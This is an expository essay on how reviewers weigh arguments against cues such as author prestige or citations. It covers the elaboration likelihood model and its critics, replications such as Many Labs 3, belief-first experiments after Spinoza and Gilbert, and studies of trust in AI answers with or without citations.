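A patient who follows her doctor's advice without understanding the biochemistry is usually right to do so. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, cite work by Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier showing that simple rules can outperform elaborate statistical models in the right setting. They add that such rules need reliable information, which they describe as "honest signals", a term from signalling theory for signals that take substantial resources to produce or are hard to manipulate.

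Whether to trust a credential depends on its cue validity. In the earlier example, familiar colleagues made 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, so a familiar name triples the odds that a claim is true. If half of all claims are true, 75 per cent of those from familiar colleagues are true. If familiar colleagues had made 40 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones, their names would be no guide to whether a claim was true, however distinguished they were.

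A non-expert often can't count how many of an expert's claims are true, but she can sometimes check the expert's record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2001 that someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse arrives when he predicted. This requires that somebody has checked how the earlier claims turned out. An engineer whose last hundred changes ran for a year without faults has such a record. But if reviewers merely approved the changes, and did so because of his name, their approvals are not evidence of his skill.

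The source's record must also concern the kind of claim at issue. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed 160 students an advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Most people in a pretest had considered celebrity irrelevant to the merits of a razor, yet it still influenced the students' attitudes, especially among those with little at stake in the product. In an earlier experiment with a shampoo, attractive endorsers swayed involved and uninvolved students equally. Petty and colleagues suspect that the endorsers' hair served as evidence of what the shampoo could do. Most credentials fall between these two examples in relevance. A chemistry professor's title, for instance, has some bearing on a claim about cancer, but less than a record of research on that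 cancer would.

Credentials also stop helping when both sides have them, as in the versions of the PCB trial where the two professors were equally eminent.

Unlike patients, reviewers have a further reason to be cautious about authority. A journal's editor already knows, or can find out, who wrote a paper. A referee who recommends it because the author is eminent gives the editor no new information, though her recommendation looks like a second opinion. Even if eminent authors are usually right, she will let through all their mistakes.

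### A Nobel laureate under review

In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher had written together. The referees saw the laureate's name alone, the junior author's name alone, or no name. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw the junior author's name. Researchers were also more likely to agree to review the paper when the laureate's name was on it.

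On the normal curve used in signal detection theory, 65 and 23 per cent are about 1.1 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference in acceptance bias between the credulous and the suspicious code reviewer in the earlier example. But verdicts on a single paper cannot show whether the names made referees worse at telling good work from bad, or which verdict the paper deserved.

In 2016 Kanu Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopaedic journal a made-up paper with subtle, deliberate errors. Of the reviewers who could see the names of its supposedly prestigious authors, 87 per cent recommended acceptance, compared with 68 per cent of those who could not. Both groups found about the same number of errors, but those who saw the names rated the methods more highly, as one would expect from Chaiken and Maheswaran's result.

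Real submissions show a similar pattern. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins and colleagues reported a trial at a computer science conference in which each paper had two referees who could see the authors' names and two who could not. For papers by famous authors, seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6. The quality of the papers would not explain this difference, since both pairs of referees judged the same ones. If Kusumegi and colleagues are right that referees will turn to reputation as polished prose becomes a weaker sign of quality, the advantage could grow.

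### Citations as borrowed authority

An author with little authority can gain some by citing others. AI systems now do this routinely, and Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect on 4,927 American adults. They took real answers from Google's AI search on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and showed them to some people with reference links and to others without. Some of the references were genuine and others were broken or invented. The references raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and it made no difference whether they were valid. The effect was significant for only three of the nine topics.

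In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citation, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or drawn at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

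Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their own figures hardly support this. In their analysis, a citation added 0.39 points and randomness took away 0.27, which leaves about 0.13 points for a random citation, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The penalty for randomness is also odd, because people could see where a citation led only by pointing at its number with the mouse, which they did for just 193 of 1,976 answers. If those answers had each lost 0.6 points, the average would have fallen by only 0.06. Much of the penalty probably reflects chance differences between the groups, since the analysis treats ten ratings by one person as if ten people had given them. Li and Aral's larger experiment provides more reliable evidence.

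People rarely look at sources elsewhere either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1 per cent of visits to a page with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in it. Many of those visitors may only have wanted a quick answer. But even when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, the 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) pointed at no more than about 22 per cent of references and clicked on about 12 per cent. Most of the systems still got satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5, including some with poor references. Users interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) trusted links on matters of fact whatever website they led to. These users came from a university, where people expect a citation to support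 the sentence it follows.

That expectation is less safe with AI answers. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared 2.8 million search results and found that AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional search did. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. Experts objected to a cited source in more than a third of the web-search answers they examined, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Fluent, relevant answers also relied on such sources, so readers could not judge the sources by the quality of the answer.

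Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found that irrelevant citations were associated with winning a vote almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as citations that supported the claim (0.285). A language model classified the citations, and the analysis is correlational, so something else about heavily cited answers may have pleased the voters. Voters also favoured answers that cited programming sites, community blogs and social media, and were less keen on those citing Wikipedia, which simple deference to authority would not predict. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for the news.

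Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers less when they had checked the citations. They interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but their data cannot rule out that people lost trust because of what they saw. However, finding an irrelevant source did not lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers.

Opening the source is useful to a reviewer if it helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim about a dataset. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation. Program code did not lower their ratings of incorrect claims as much, presumably because it was harder to read. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should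 I Trust This?*, cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI system but still relied on it too much.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, so participants could not open any sources. The wrong answers were badly wrong, and one gave a starting dose five times too high. People rated correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones at 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are impressions in the signal detection sense, d' was about 0.16, compared with 2.12 for the code reviewer who reads the code. Icons for sources made little difference, and after correction for multiple comparisons no type of indicator differed reliably from another in its effect on perceived accuracy.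 Marking an answer as high rather than low confidence raised its rating by 0.15 points, as much as being correct did. After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, these indicators no longer affected trust.

### When the source is an AI

Li and Aral also tested AI as a source by presenting identical text as either AI search or an ordinary search result. On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it. The difference was significant for only one topic, inflation, and that result was the only one whose significance changed when they rechecked their findings by reshuffling the groups. People with a college degree, those who worked in technology and frequent users of AI trusted the AI version more than others did.

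Unlike this experiment, one by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi compared true and false content. In 2024 they reported that 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate. The label lowered ratings whether the headlines were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them. Its effect was about a third as strong as that of the label "false". Participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole item without human supervision.

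A label that lowers belief in true and false claims equally does not help people tell them apart. The reviewer described earlier accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If a label lowers her impression of every answer by a fifth of a standard deviation, she will accept about 74 and 33 per cent, and her d' will stay at 1.1. She avoids some errors but makes about as many new ones, so the label is worthwhile only where accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one.

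Labels may have less effect when the reader has arguments to consider. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the message was, although nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed the label. Altay and Gilardi's result may differ because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source. The word "expert" may also have offset some of the distrust of AI.

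Readers mostly cannot recognise AI-written text without a label. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people trying to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Shulman and colleagues found little sign that people could identify AI-written health advice, even with training or personal experience of the illness. They also describe an experiment in which readers distrusted marketplace profiles they suspected were AI-written, but only when human-written profiles appeared alongside them. If the same is true of labels, they may have less effect once most of what people read carries one.

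## How well the two-route account has held up

Researchers who test the two-route account call arguments strong if they impress people who think about them carefully. In 1990 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes part of the theory true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes him as saying that finding that strong arguments persuade people who think hard is like finding that bachelors are unmarried. If strong arguments fail to persuade careful readers, researchers can always conclude that the arguments were not strong or the readers were not careful.

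The objection holds for careful readers, but the definition doesn't determine how distracted or indifferent readers will respond. For example, it didn't guarantee the 1976 finding that distraction lowered agreement with strong arguments.

The definition still gives researchers an excuse when a prediction fails. Obertynski's students did not perceive the intended difference between strong and weak arguments, so he concluded that the main prediction could not be tested, not that it had failed. That was reasonable, but a researcher could use the same reasoning to dismiss any unwelcome result. A fair test needs a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether participants saw the difference.

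### What careful readers miss

O'Keefe suggested judging the arguments by a standard that does not depend on readers' reactions. In the 2002 project, two judges did this for the 18 arguments that Petty and Cacioppo used in favour of a graduation exam, asking fixed questions about each one, such as whether anything else could explain the result it cited. About 90 per cent of their answers were favourable for the strong arguments, compared with 71 per cent for the weak ones. The strong arguments were therefore better by a standard other than persuasiveness, though they had gaps. According to one, grades at Duke University had risen by 31 per cent since it introduced such an exam, because students worked harder and staff taught better. The judges pointed out that students might instead have stopped studying irrelevant subjects.

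The judges found that the strong arguments promised consequences that were both more desirable and more likely. Areni and Lutz's participants had noticed only the difference in desirability. To test whether readers respond to likelihood alone, the 2002 project gave 60 Dutch students three arguments for an oral graduation exam. The promised benefits were the same in every version, but the weak versions contained flaws in the reasoning. One used a 34 per cent rise in grades at a university that had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. Another relied on a teacher for evidence that the exam improved teaching.

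Students who might have to sit the exam liked it no more after the sound arguments than after the flawed ones. With 15 students per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. However, the students listed 302 thoughts about the message, and only two mentioned the flaws.

*Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, reports a later experiment that independently varied participants' involvement and how well the arguments supported the desirability and the likelihood of the consequences. Better support for desirability made the arguments more persuasive, but better support for likelihood made no difference. Involvement did not change either effect, so the experiment did not confirm the central prediction of the two-route account.

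These results suggest that a reviewer can care about a claim, read the argument for it and still miss what is wrong with it. Suppose an engineer reports that his change made pages load a third faster, and that he measured this in the week the company installed new servers. A reviewer who wants faster pages may think hard about how much users will like them without asking whether the servers explain the gain.

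### Cues as short evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, accept most of the earlier results but dispute the reason for them. They argue that people use cues and arguments in the same way, as evidence. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener agrees because she believes that governments should ban anything that harms the ozone layer. Another agrees because he believes that experts are usually right and knows that Dr Smith is an expert. Each has applied an if-then rule to a fact, so in their view the difference between a cue and an argument matters little.

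Kruglanski and Thompson's theory, the unimodel, holds that the effect of evidence depends on how relevant it seems, how much work it takes to use and when it arrives. Load should push people towards whatever evidence is easiest to use, whether it concerns the author or the subject. On this view, cues seemed special only because experimenters had made them short and put them first. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 prominent experiments and judged the cue easier to process in every one. Their table has the cue coming first in ten and alongside the arguments in three, although their text gives nine and four. But two of the 13, including Chaiken's 1980 experiment, gave the cue and the arguments about equal length, so length cannot explain all the earlier results.

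In their own experiments, University of Maryland students read a one-page résumé of a David Whittaker, then his letter giving six arguments for a graduation exam. The résumé presented him as a specialist either in university curricula or in physical education for schoolchildren. In the first experiment, his expertise had no reliable effect on students who thought the exam would apply only at distant universities. Those who thought it might apply at their own agreed with the curriculum specialist 1.17 points more than with the physical education specialist, on a scale from −4 to 4. In the classic experiments, by contrast, involvement had reduced the source's influence.

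In the next two experiments, all the students thought the exam might affect them, and half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. In the third experiment, some students got a two-sentence summary instead of the résumé. The table shows, in points, how much more the students agreed with the curriculum specialist than with the physical education specialist.

| Information about the author | No load | Load |
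|---|---|---|
| One-page résumé, second experiment | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| One-page résumé, third experiment | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Two sentences, third experiment | 1.09 | 1.86 |

Load eliminated the specialist's advantage when students had to read a page to learn about the author's background, but not when two sentences described it. In both experiments, distracted students leaned towards the author with the less relevant background. This is a problem for the unimodel, which predicts that load should bring the difference between the authors close to zero. The preference was close to statistical significance in the third experiment, but with about 16 students per group, it may be due to chance.

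The fourth experiment left out the source and gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones. Uninvolved students agreed 1.27 points more when the short arguments were strong than when they were weak, but the quality of the long ones made almost no difference (0.08). Among involved students, argument quality made a difference of 0.20 points for the short arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. The short arguments worked as cues had in earlier experiments, which is the best evidence for the unimodel. But they also came first, so either their brevity or their position could explain the result.

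Supporters of the two older models can reply that neither model restricted cues to facts about the source. Petty and Cacioppo allow the same feature to be a cue for one reader and an argument for another, so an involved student who studies a relevant résumé may be weighing evidence. Chaiken and her colleagues wrote in 1989 that personal relevance can strengthen heuristic processing, because people who care look harder for cues. The older models can therefore accommodate an involved reader who attends closely to the source, but this flexibility makes them less definite about what a given reader will do. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* notes the criticism that such flexibility makes that model hard to falsify.

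Another possible reply is that the résumé biased how students read the letter, which mixed strong and fairly weak arguments. Chaiken and Maheswaran had found such a bias with ambiguous messages. To check, Kruglanski and Thompson sorted the thoughts that students listed afterwards. The long résumé influenced students through general thoughts about the exam and new arguments for or against it, not through thoughts about the letter's arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson concluded that this was not the biased elaboration that the older models describe. However, they quote Petty and colleagues as instructing researchers to discard only thoughts clearly irrelevant to the topic, so general thoughts about the exam would count as elaboration. With the two-sentence summary, students' thoughts about the letter's arguments did explain part of the source's influence, as Chaiken and Maheswaran would have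 predicted.

The unimodel makes a different prediction about some reviewers. Kruglanski and Thompson suggest that in a trial, lawyers may argue at length over an expert's qualifications before he makes one or two short points. An overloaded juror might then follow the points but lose track of the qualifications, and so rely less on the source than an attentive juror would. Kruglanski and Thompson agree that the two-route models work well when a brief cue precedes long arguments. This is usually the case in code review, where reviewers see a colleague's name before they read his explanation.

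### Using arguments and cues together

Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, objected to the elaboration likelihood model on other grounds. He took it to mean that people must choose between processing the arguments and processing the cues. He asked why someone who cares about an issue could not put in more effort and use both, and why someone who wants to save effort would process anything at all. Stiff later wrote, with Mongeau, the textbook that criticises the thought-disruption theory of distraction, so that criticism comes from a party to the dispute.

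Stiff preferred Daniel Kahneman's 1973 model of attention, in which people have more capacity when a task demands more and can divide that capacity between tasks. On this view, a reader who starts to care a little should pay more attention to both the arguments and the source. The source would lose influence only when she cares a great deal, because the arguments would then take up so much of her attention.

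Stiff tested this with a meta-analysis of experiments on supporting information, such as evidence, and source credibility. The more involved people were, the more the supporting information influenced them. The influence of credibility rose with involvement up to a point and then fell, whereas the simplest version of the two-route account predicts a steady fall. The results for knowledge fit neither Stiff's hypotheses nor the two-route account. Knowledge did not change how much the supporting information influenced people, and it changed the influence of credibility in a way he had not predicted. This weakens the case that reviewers who lack knowledge rely on cues instead of arguments. That case already rested partly on the uncertain results of Wood and colleagues.

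Petty and three colleagues replied to Stiff in 1987. In 1994 Petty wrote that at most points on the continuum there is likely to be "some co-occurrence of processes and some joint impact", so the model does not force people to choose between the two routes. The model can also explain a rise and fall in the effect of credibility like the one Stiff found, because a moderately interested reader may use the source to decide whether a message is worth examining. In a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues, people scrutinised arguments more closely when the source was socially attractive, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If most of the experiments Stiff combined had used strong arguments, this extra scrutiny would look like a direct effect of credibility. His meta-analysis cannot rule this out, because it compares separate experiments whose participants happened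 to differ in how involved they were.

Both explanations imply that a famous name does not always sway the least interested reviewer most, since she may be paying so little attention that she hardly notices it.

Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis addressed the other half of the account, the influence of argument quality. According to Simply Psychology, it combined 134 effects and broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. But if journals mostly published small experiments that worked, a meta-analysis will overestimate the average effect, and adding more such experiments will not correct it. Large replications avoid this problem when researchers commit to reporting the result whatever it is.

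### A replication in twenty laboratories

In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested whether argument quality matters more to people high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. They chose students who scored in the top or bottom third on a questionnaire measuring this trait and gave them either strong or weak arguments for a graduation exam. Argument quality mattered much more to the students high in need for cognition.

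Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the experiment with 2,365 students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. It was one of ten effects they tested, mainly to see whether the results of psychology experiments change over the academic semester. Students rated the strong arguments as better than the weak ones, but need for cognition did not affect the size of the gap.

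The gap between ratings of strong and weak arguments was also much smaller than in 1983. The published effect sizes imply a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations in the original experiment and about 0.37 in the replication. A gap that small leaves little room for need for cognition to affect it. Ebersole and colleagues considered this explanation, but the effect of need for cognition was no larger, and if anything smaller, at sites with larger gaps.

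The replication also used a six-item questionnaire with a reliability of 0.67, whereas the original had 34 items and a reliability of 0.87. By the usual correction, this lower reliability would shrink the effect by only about 12 per cent. Leaving out the middle third of students, as the original experiment had done, did not produce the effect either.

Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 with a list of possible flaws in the Many Labs replication. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them and obtained the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated that comparison with 1,219 people at nine sites. The revised procedure again produced the predicted pattern, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found. The difference between the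 two procedures was not significant (p = 0.135), so this study did not establish that the Many Labs procedure was at fault.

For three of the results, the table shows how much the gap in ratings between strong and weak arguments grew with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. The gap is in standard deviations of the ratings, and the figures are rough conversions from the published effect sizes.

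| Experiment | Participants | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1983 | 114 | 0.8 |
| Many Labs 3, 2016 | 2,365 | about 0 |
| Revised procedure, 2017 | 1,219 across both procedures | 0.3 (0.15 to 0.47) |

Ebersole and colleagues recommend the revised procedure for future work, provided the samples are large. A researcher would need about 320 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they found, and about 1,300 if the true effect is at the lower end of their range. Both 1976 distraction experiments were much smaller.

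In August 2026, FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, listed Many Labs 3 as the only replication of the 1983 experiment and recorded the outcome as "mixed". The large AI persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't make up for this shortage of replications, because they did not cross pretested strong and weak arguments with load or motivation.

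### Beyond students and exams

In most of these results, people who are less willing to think respond less to the quality of arguments. The size of this effect varies, and the larger experiments found smaller ones. The replications also varied a personality trait, not load. The evidence that load itself makes people less responsive to argument quality comes from experiments with between 54 and 164 people, most of which found an effect in that direction.

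If the effect of load is similar in size to the 2017 result, an overloaded reviewer can still usually tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suppose the average ratings of strong and weak arguments differ by 1 standard deviation for a rested reader and by 0.7 for a busy one. Given one strong and one weak message, the rested reader would rate the strong one higher about 76 per cent of the time and the busy one about 69 per cent. In the invented example used earlier to explain the test, load had a much larger effect than these replications suggest.

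Much of the evidence also comes from students reading about one invented policy. A compulsory graduation exam was the topic of the 1981, 1983 and 1984 experiments, all four of Kruglanski and Thompson's, Albarracin and Wyer's, and both large replications. The topic suits the theory, since students know what exams are like and will care about one they might have to sit. But whether to introduce an exam has no correct answer, and students need no training to have an opinion about it, whereas a referee or a code reviewer has to decide whether a technical claim is true. Many Labs 3 also recruited 737 online participants, whose average age was 35, but left the exam experiment out of their version because the policy concerned the participant's own university.

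The evidence that professionals are influenced by authors' names is better, but neither the experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper nor the one at the orthopaedic journal varied how busy the referees were. We therefore cannot tell from them whether load makes professionals rely more on names.

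## Whether people believe first and doubt later

According to the two-route account, a reviewer who is too busy to examine a claim relies on a cue, such as the author's name. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, suggested that she may accept the claim even without a cue. They revived the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza's idea that understanding a statement includes accepting it. On this view, rejecting the statement is a separate, later step that takes attention, so a reviewer who is interrupted before then goes on believing the claim.

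Gilbert and colleagues contrasted this Spinozan view with that of René Descartes, who thought that people can understand an idea without accepting it and then judge whether it is true. On the Cartesian view, someone who is interrupted before judging an idea remains undecided. Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so a book without a tag is one she has not read yet. A Spinozan librarian saves work by tagging only the fiction, but a new novel then looks like nonfiction until she has read it. Both librarians give the same answers once they have read all their books, so an experimenter has to interrupt them to tell them apart.

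### Interrupted at the word "false"

In one experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas read sentences that supposedly translated words of the Hopi language, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were invented, so the students had to rely on the computer, which usually displayed "true" or "false" a few seconds after each sentence. Sometimes a tone sounded just after this label appeared, and they had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they could answer that a sentence was true or false, that they had received no information about it, or that they had never seen it.

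In another experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. The table shows how often participants in the two experiments later identified the sentences and smiles correctly.

| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |
| Genuine smiles | 60% | 65% |
| False smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption made people worse at identifying what was false but not what was true, as the Spinozan view predicts. The women did no better when they learned beforehand that a smile was false, which suggests that a warning does not prevent the initial belief.

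But each student was interrupted on only two false sentences. Students remembered 33% of false sentences as true when they were interrupted and 21% when they were not, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.067).

In a third experiment, which involved no interruptions, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged statements about it. They correctly rejected a false statement 75.5 per cent of the time if they had speed-read it about ten seconds earlier without judging it, compared with 83.1 per cent if they had not. Familiarity might explain this, since people tend to find repeated statements more believable. Gilbert and colleagues reply that students who had judged a false statement the first time did better on it the second time, so repetition alone did no harm. But those students may have remembered their earlier answer.

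### Sentencing on false evidence

These experiments tested what people remembered or judged to be true. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether false statements also affect decisions. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe, participants read reports of robberies and played the role of the judge. The colour of the text showed which statements were false. The false statements made the crime look worse in some reports and more excusable in others. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5.

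The essay *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* gives the average prison sentences they recommended, in years.

| False statements | Full attention | Watching for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Made the crime look worse | 7.03 | 11.15 |
| Made the crime look more excusable | 6.03 | 5.83 |

The false statements made a difference of one year among attentive readers and more than five years among busy ones. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a college student they had read about.

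Blocked counterarguing cannot easily explain this, because these readers only had to disregard statements already marked as false, not think of objections. If Gilbert and colleagues are right, an overloaded reviewer can still come to believe a claim that has been flagged as false.

However, almost all the extra influence came from the statements that made the crime look worse. Busy readers should also have believed the false excuses and given much shorter sentences, but their sentences were only 0.2 years shorter than those of attentive readers. A false detail about violence may affect how readers see the robber even if they don't believe it. Busy readers may also have missed some of the colours and assumed that statements in a crime report are true.

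### Falsehoods that tell the reader something

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a student almost nothing about twyrins. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this was why the students remembered false sentences so poorly. If a statement is uninformative when false, a person can only store it with a note that it is false, and she may forget the note if she is interrupted. But if she learns that the statement "George owns a television" is false, she can remember George as unusual.

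Researchers showed 20 Princeton students photographs of people, each with a statement marked true or false. Some statements were informative when false, such as that the person is a liberal, and others were not, such as that the person drinks tea for breakfast. Interrupting the students led them to remember more false statements as true, but only for statements that were uninformative when false. They remembered the other false statements as accurately as true ones.

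A second experiment, with 16 students, tested whether people treat a statement as true without being told whether it is. After each statement, the students decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster if something has just brought its meaning to mind. After reading that a person thinks things turn out for the best, the students recognised words like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average if the statement was marked true, 721 if marked false and 698 if they did not yet know. The result for false statements is compatible with the Spinozan view, because the students had four seconds with each statement and could have rejected it by then. The result for statements of unknown truth is harder to reconcile with that view, because the students had no reason to reject them.

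Prior knowledge also seems to affect whether people believe first. In four experiments published in 2009, Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann found the Spinozan pattern with statements about which people knew little, such as that toothpaste contains sulphur, but not with statements they could easily check against what they knew, such as that soft soap is edible. A specialist may therefore reject a false claim in her own field even when she is busy, while a reviewer from outside the field depends on the flag that marks it as false.

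### Forgetting and guessing

A student who has forgotten a label may guess. Let m be the chance that she remembers the label, and g the chance that she guesses "true" when she does not. Then

correct answers on true statements = m + (1 − m)g

correct answers on false statements = m + (1 − m)(1 − g)

Suppose that a participant who is not interrupted remembers 60 per cent of the labels and, when she has forgotten one, guesses "true" half the time. She gets 80 per cent of both the true and the false statements right. If interruption reduces her memory to 40 per cent for both labels, and she now guesses "true" two times in three, she still gets 80 per cent of the true statements right but only 60 per cent of the false ones. Gilbert and colleagues found this pattern, but in this example she forgot both labels equally often and never automatically believed anything.

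Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, argue that people guess "true" because most of what they hear is true. In other settings people may guess the opposite, as police officers tend to do when judging suspects. To test this explanation, Street and Kingstone showed 82 students silent clips of people speaking, labelled each clip as truth or lie, and interrupted some labels with a tone. For the interrupted clips, students who later had to answer "truth" or "lie" leaned towards "truth", but students who could also answer "unsure" did not. In an earlier experiment by Street and Richardson, people judged speakers from the moment a clip began, and their early lean towards "truth" also disappeared when they could say they were unsure.

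In 2019 Nadarevic and Erdfelder estimated memory and guessing separately. With trivia statements, the load of a second task impaired memory for both "true" and "false" labels. With Hopi sentences like those in the 1990 study, the raw scores showed the original pattern, in which load reduced correct "false" answers but not correct "true" answers. After correction for guessing, however, load had impaired only memory for "true". The researchers suggest that people concentrate on whichever label is useful, here "true", because only a true translation teaches the meaning of a word. In both experiments load made people guess "true" more often.

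Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the guessing objection in 1990. Their students tended to answer "false", not "true", when they misidentified sentences they had never seen. They were also no slower to answer about interrupted sentences, although uncertainty might have slowed them. They also had a "no information" button, so they did not have to choose between true and false. This evidence does not rule out guessing, however. A student may guess differently about a sentence she recognises than about a new one, and guesses can be quick. The button was also meant for sentences that had come without a label, so a student who remembered seeing a label but not which one had no suitable answer.

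Street and Kingstone also considered a revised Spinozan account, in which people normally reject false statements so quickly that only load reveals the initial belief. But when they let participants answer "unsure", the lean towards truth disappeared under load as well.

Other evidence for the Spinozan side concerns decisions rather than memory for labels. In 2018 Pantazi, Kissine and Klein pointed to several studies in which people based judgments on information they had been told was false. Their own experiments found that false information affected both memory and judgment even when nothing distracted the participants. This supports the idea that people lean towards belief, but it fits less well with the claim that attention is enough to undo that belief. Like the prison sentences, these results also don't show that people believed the false information when they used it.

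### Newer tests

In 2023 Ford and Nieznański found that load reduced people's recollection for true sentences, which the Spinozan view does not predict. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, ran a larger experiment, with 208 people and a preregistered analysis, but did not use load. Participants read 60 claims about invented products, supposedly tested by a consumer institute. Badges marked 48 of the claims as true or false, and the other 12 had no badge because nobody had checked them. Most of the badges were "true" for half the participants and "false" for the other half.

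Both groups remembered "true" and "false" about equally well, with estimates between 57 and 66 per cent after correction for guessing. If people tagged only falsehoods, they should have remembered "false" better. When guessing, the group that had seen mostly true claims tended to answer "true", and the other group tended to answer "false". Because nobody was distracted, the experiment tests how people store truth and falsehood, but not what they believe in the first moments after reading.

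The later experiments make it unlikely that people automatically store as true everything they understand. They leave open whether people act on claims they know to be false, and the crime reports remain the best evidence that cognitive load makes people more likely to do so.

### Unconfirmed findings, read in haste

Suppose an engineer sends a reviewer a report on why a service failed. The report lists 20 findings and flags five as unconfirmed, including the claim that a recent database change caused the failure. The reviewer has ten minutes to read it while messages keep arriving, and then has to approve or reject a plan to undo the change.

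On the Spinozan view, a reader believes each finding as she reads it, and has to withdraw that belief when she sees that the finding is flagged as unconfirmed. If a message interrupts her at that moment, she will go on believing the finding and, feeling no doubt, will have no reason to go back to it. Knowing beforehand that the report contains unconfirmed findings would not help her much, just as advance notice did not help the women who watched the smiling men. It would be safest to leave the unconfirmed findings out of the report until she has time for them.

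On the Cartesian view, haste makes the reviewer forget whether some findings were confirmed, and she fills the gaps with what she expects of such reports. Nadarevic and Bell estimate that participants remembered that a claim was unchecked only 26 to 36 per cent of the time, much less often than they remembered "true" or "false". Their estimates for memory and guessing together imply that participants who recognised an unchecked claim would have called it true about 28 per cent of the time if most claims in the study were true, and about 12 per cent of the time if most were false. At the higher rate, the reviewer would remember one or two of the five unconfirmed findings as confirmed, and haste could increase that number. In Nadarevic and Erdfelder's study, where some trivia statements were labelled "uncertain", distracted participants who had forgotten a label guessed "true" more often and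 "uncertain" less often than undistracted participants did.

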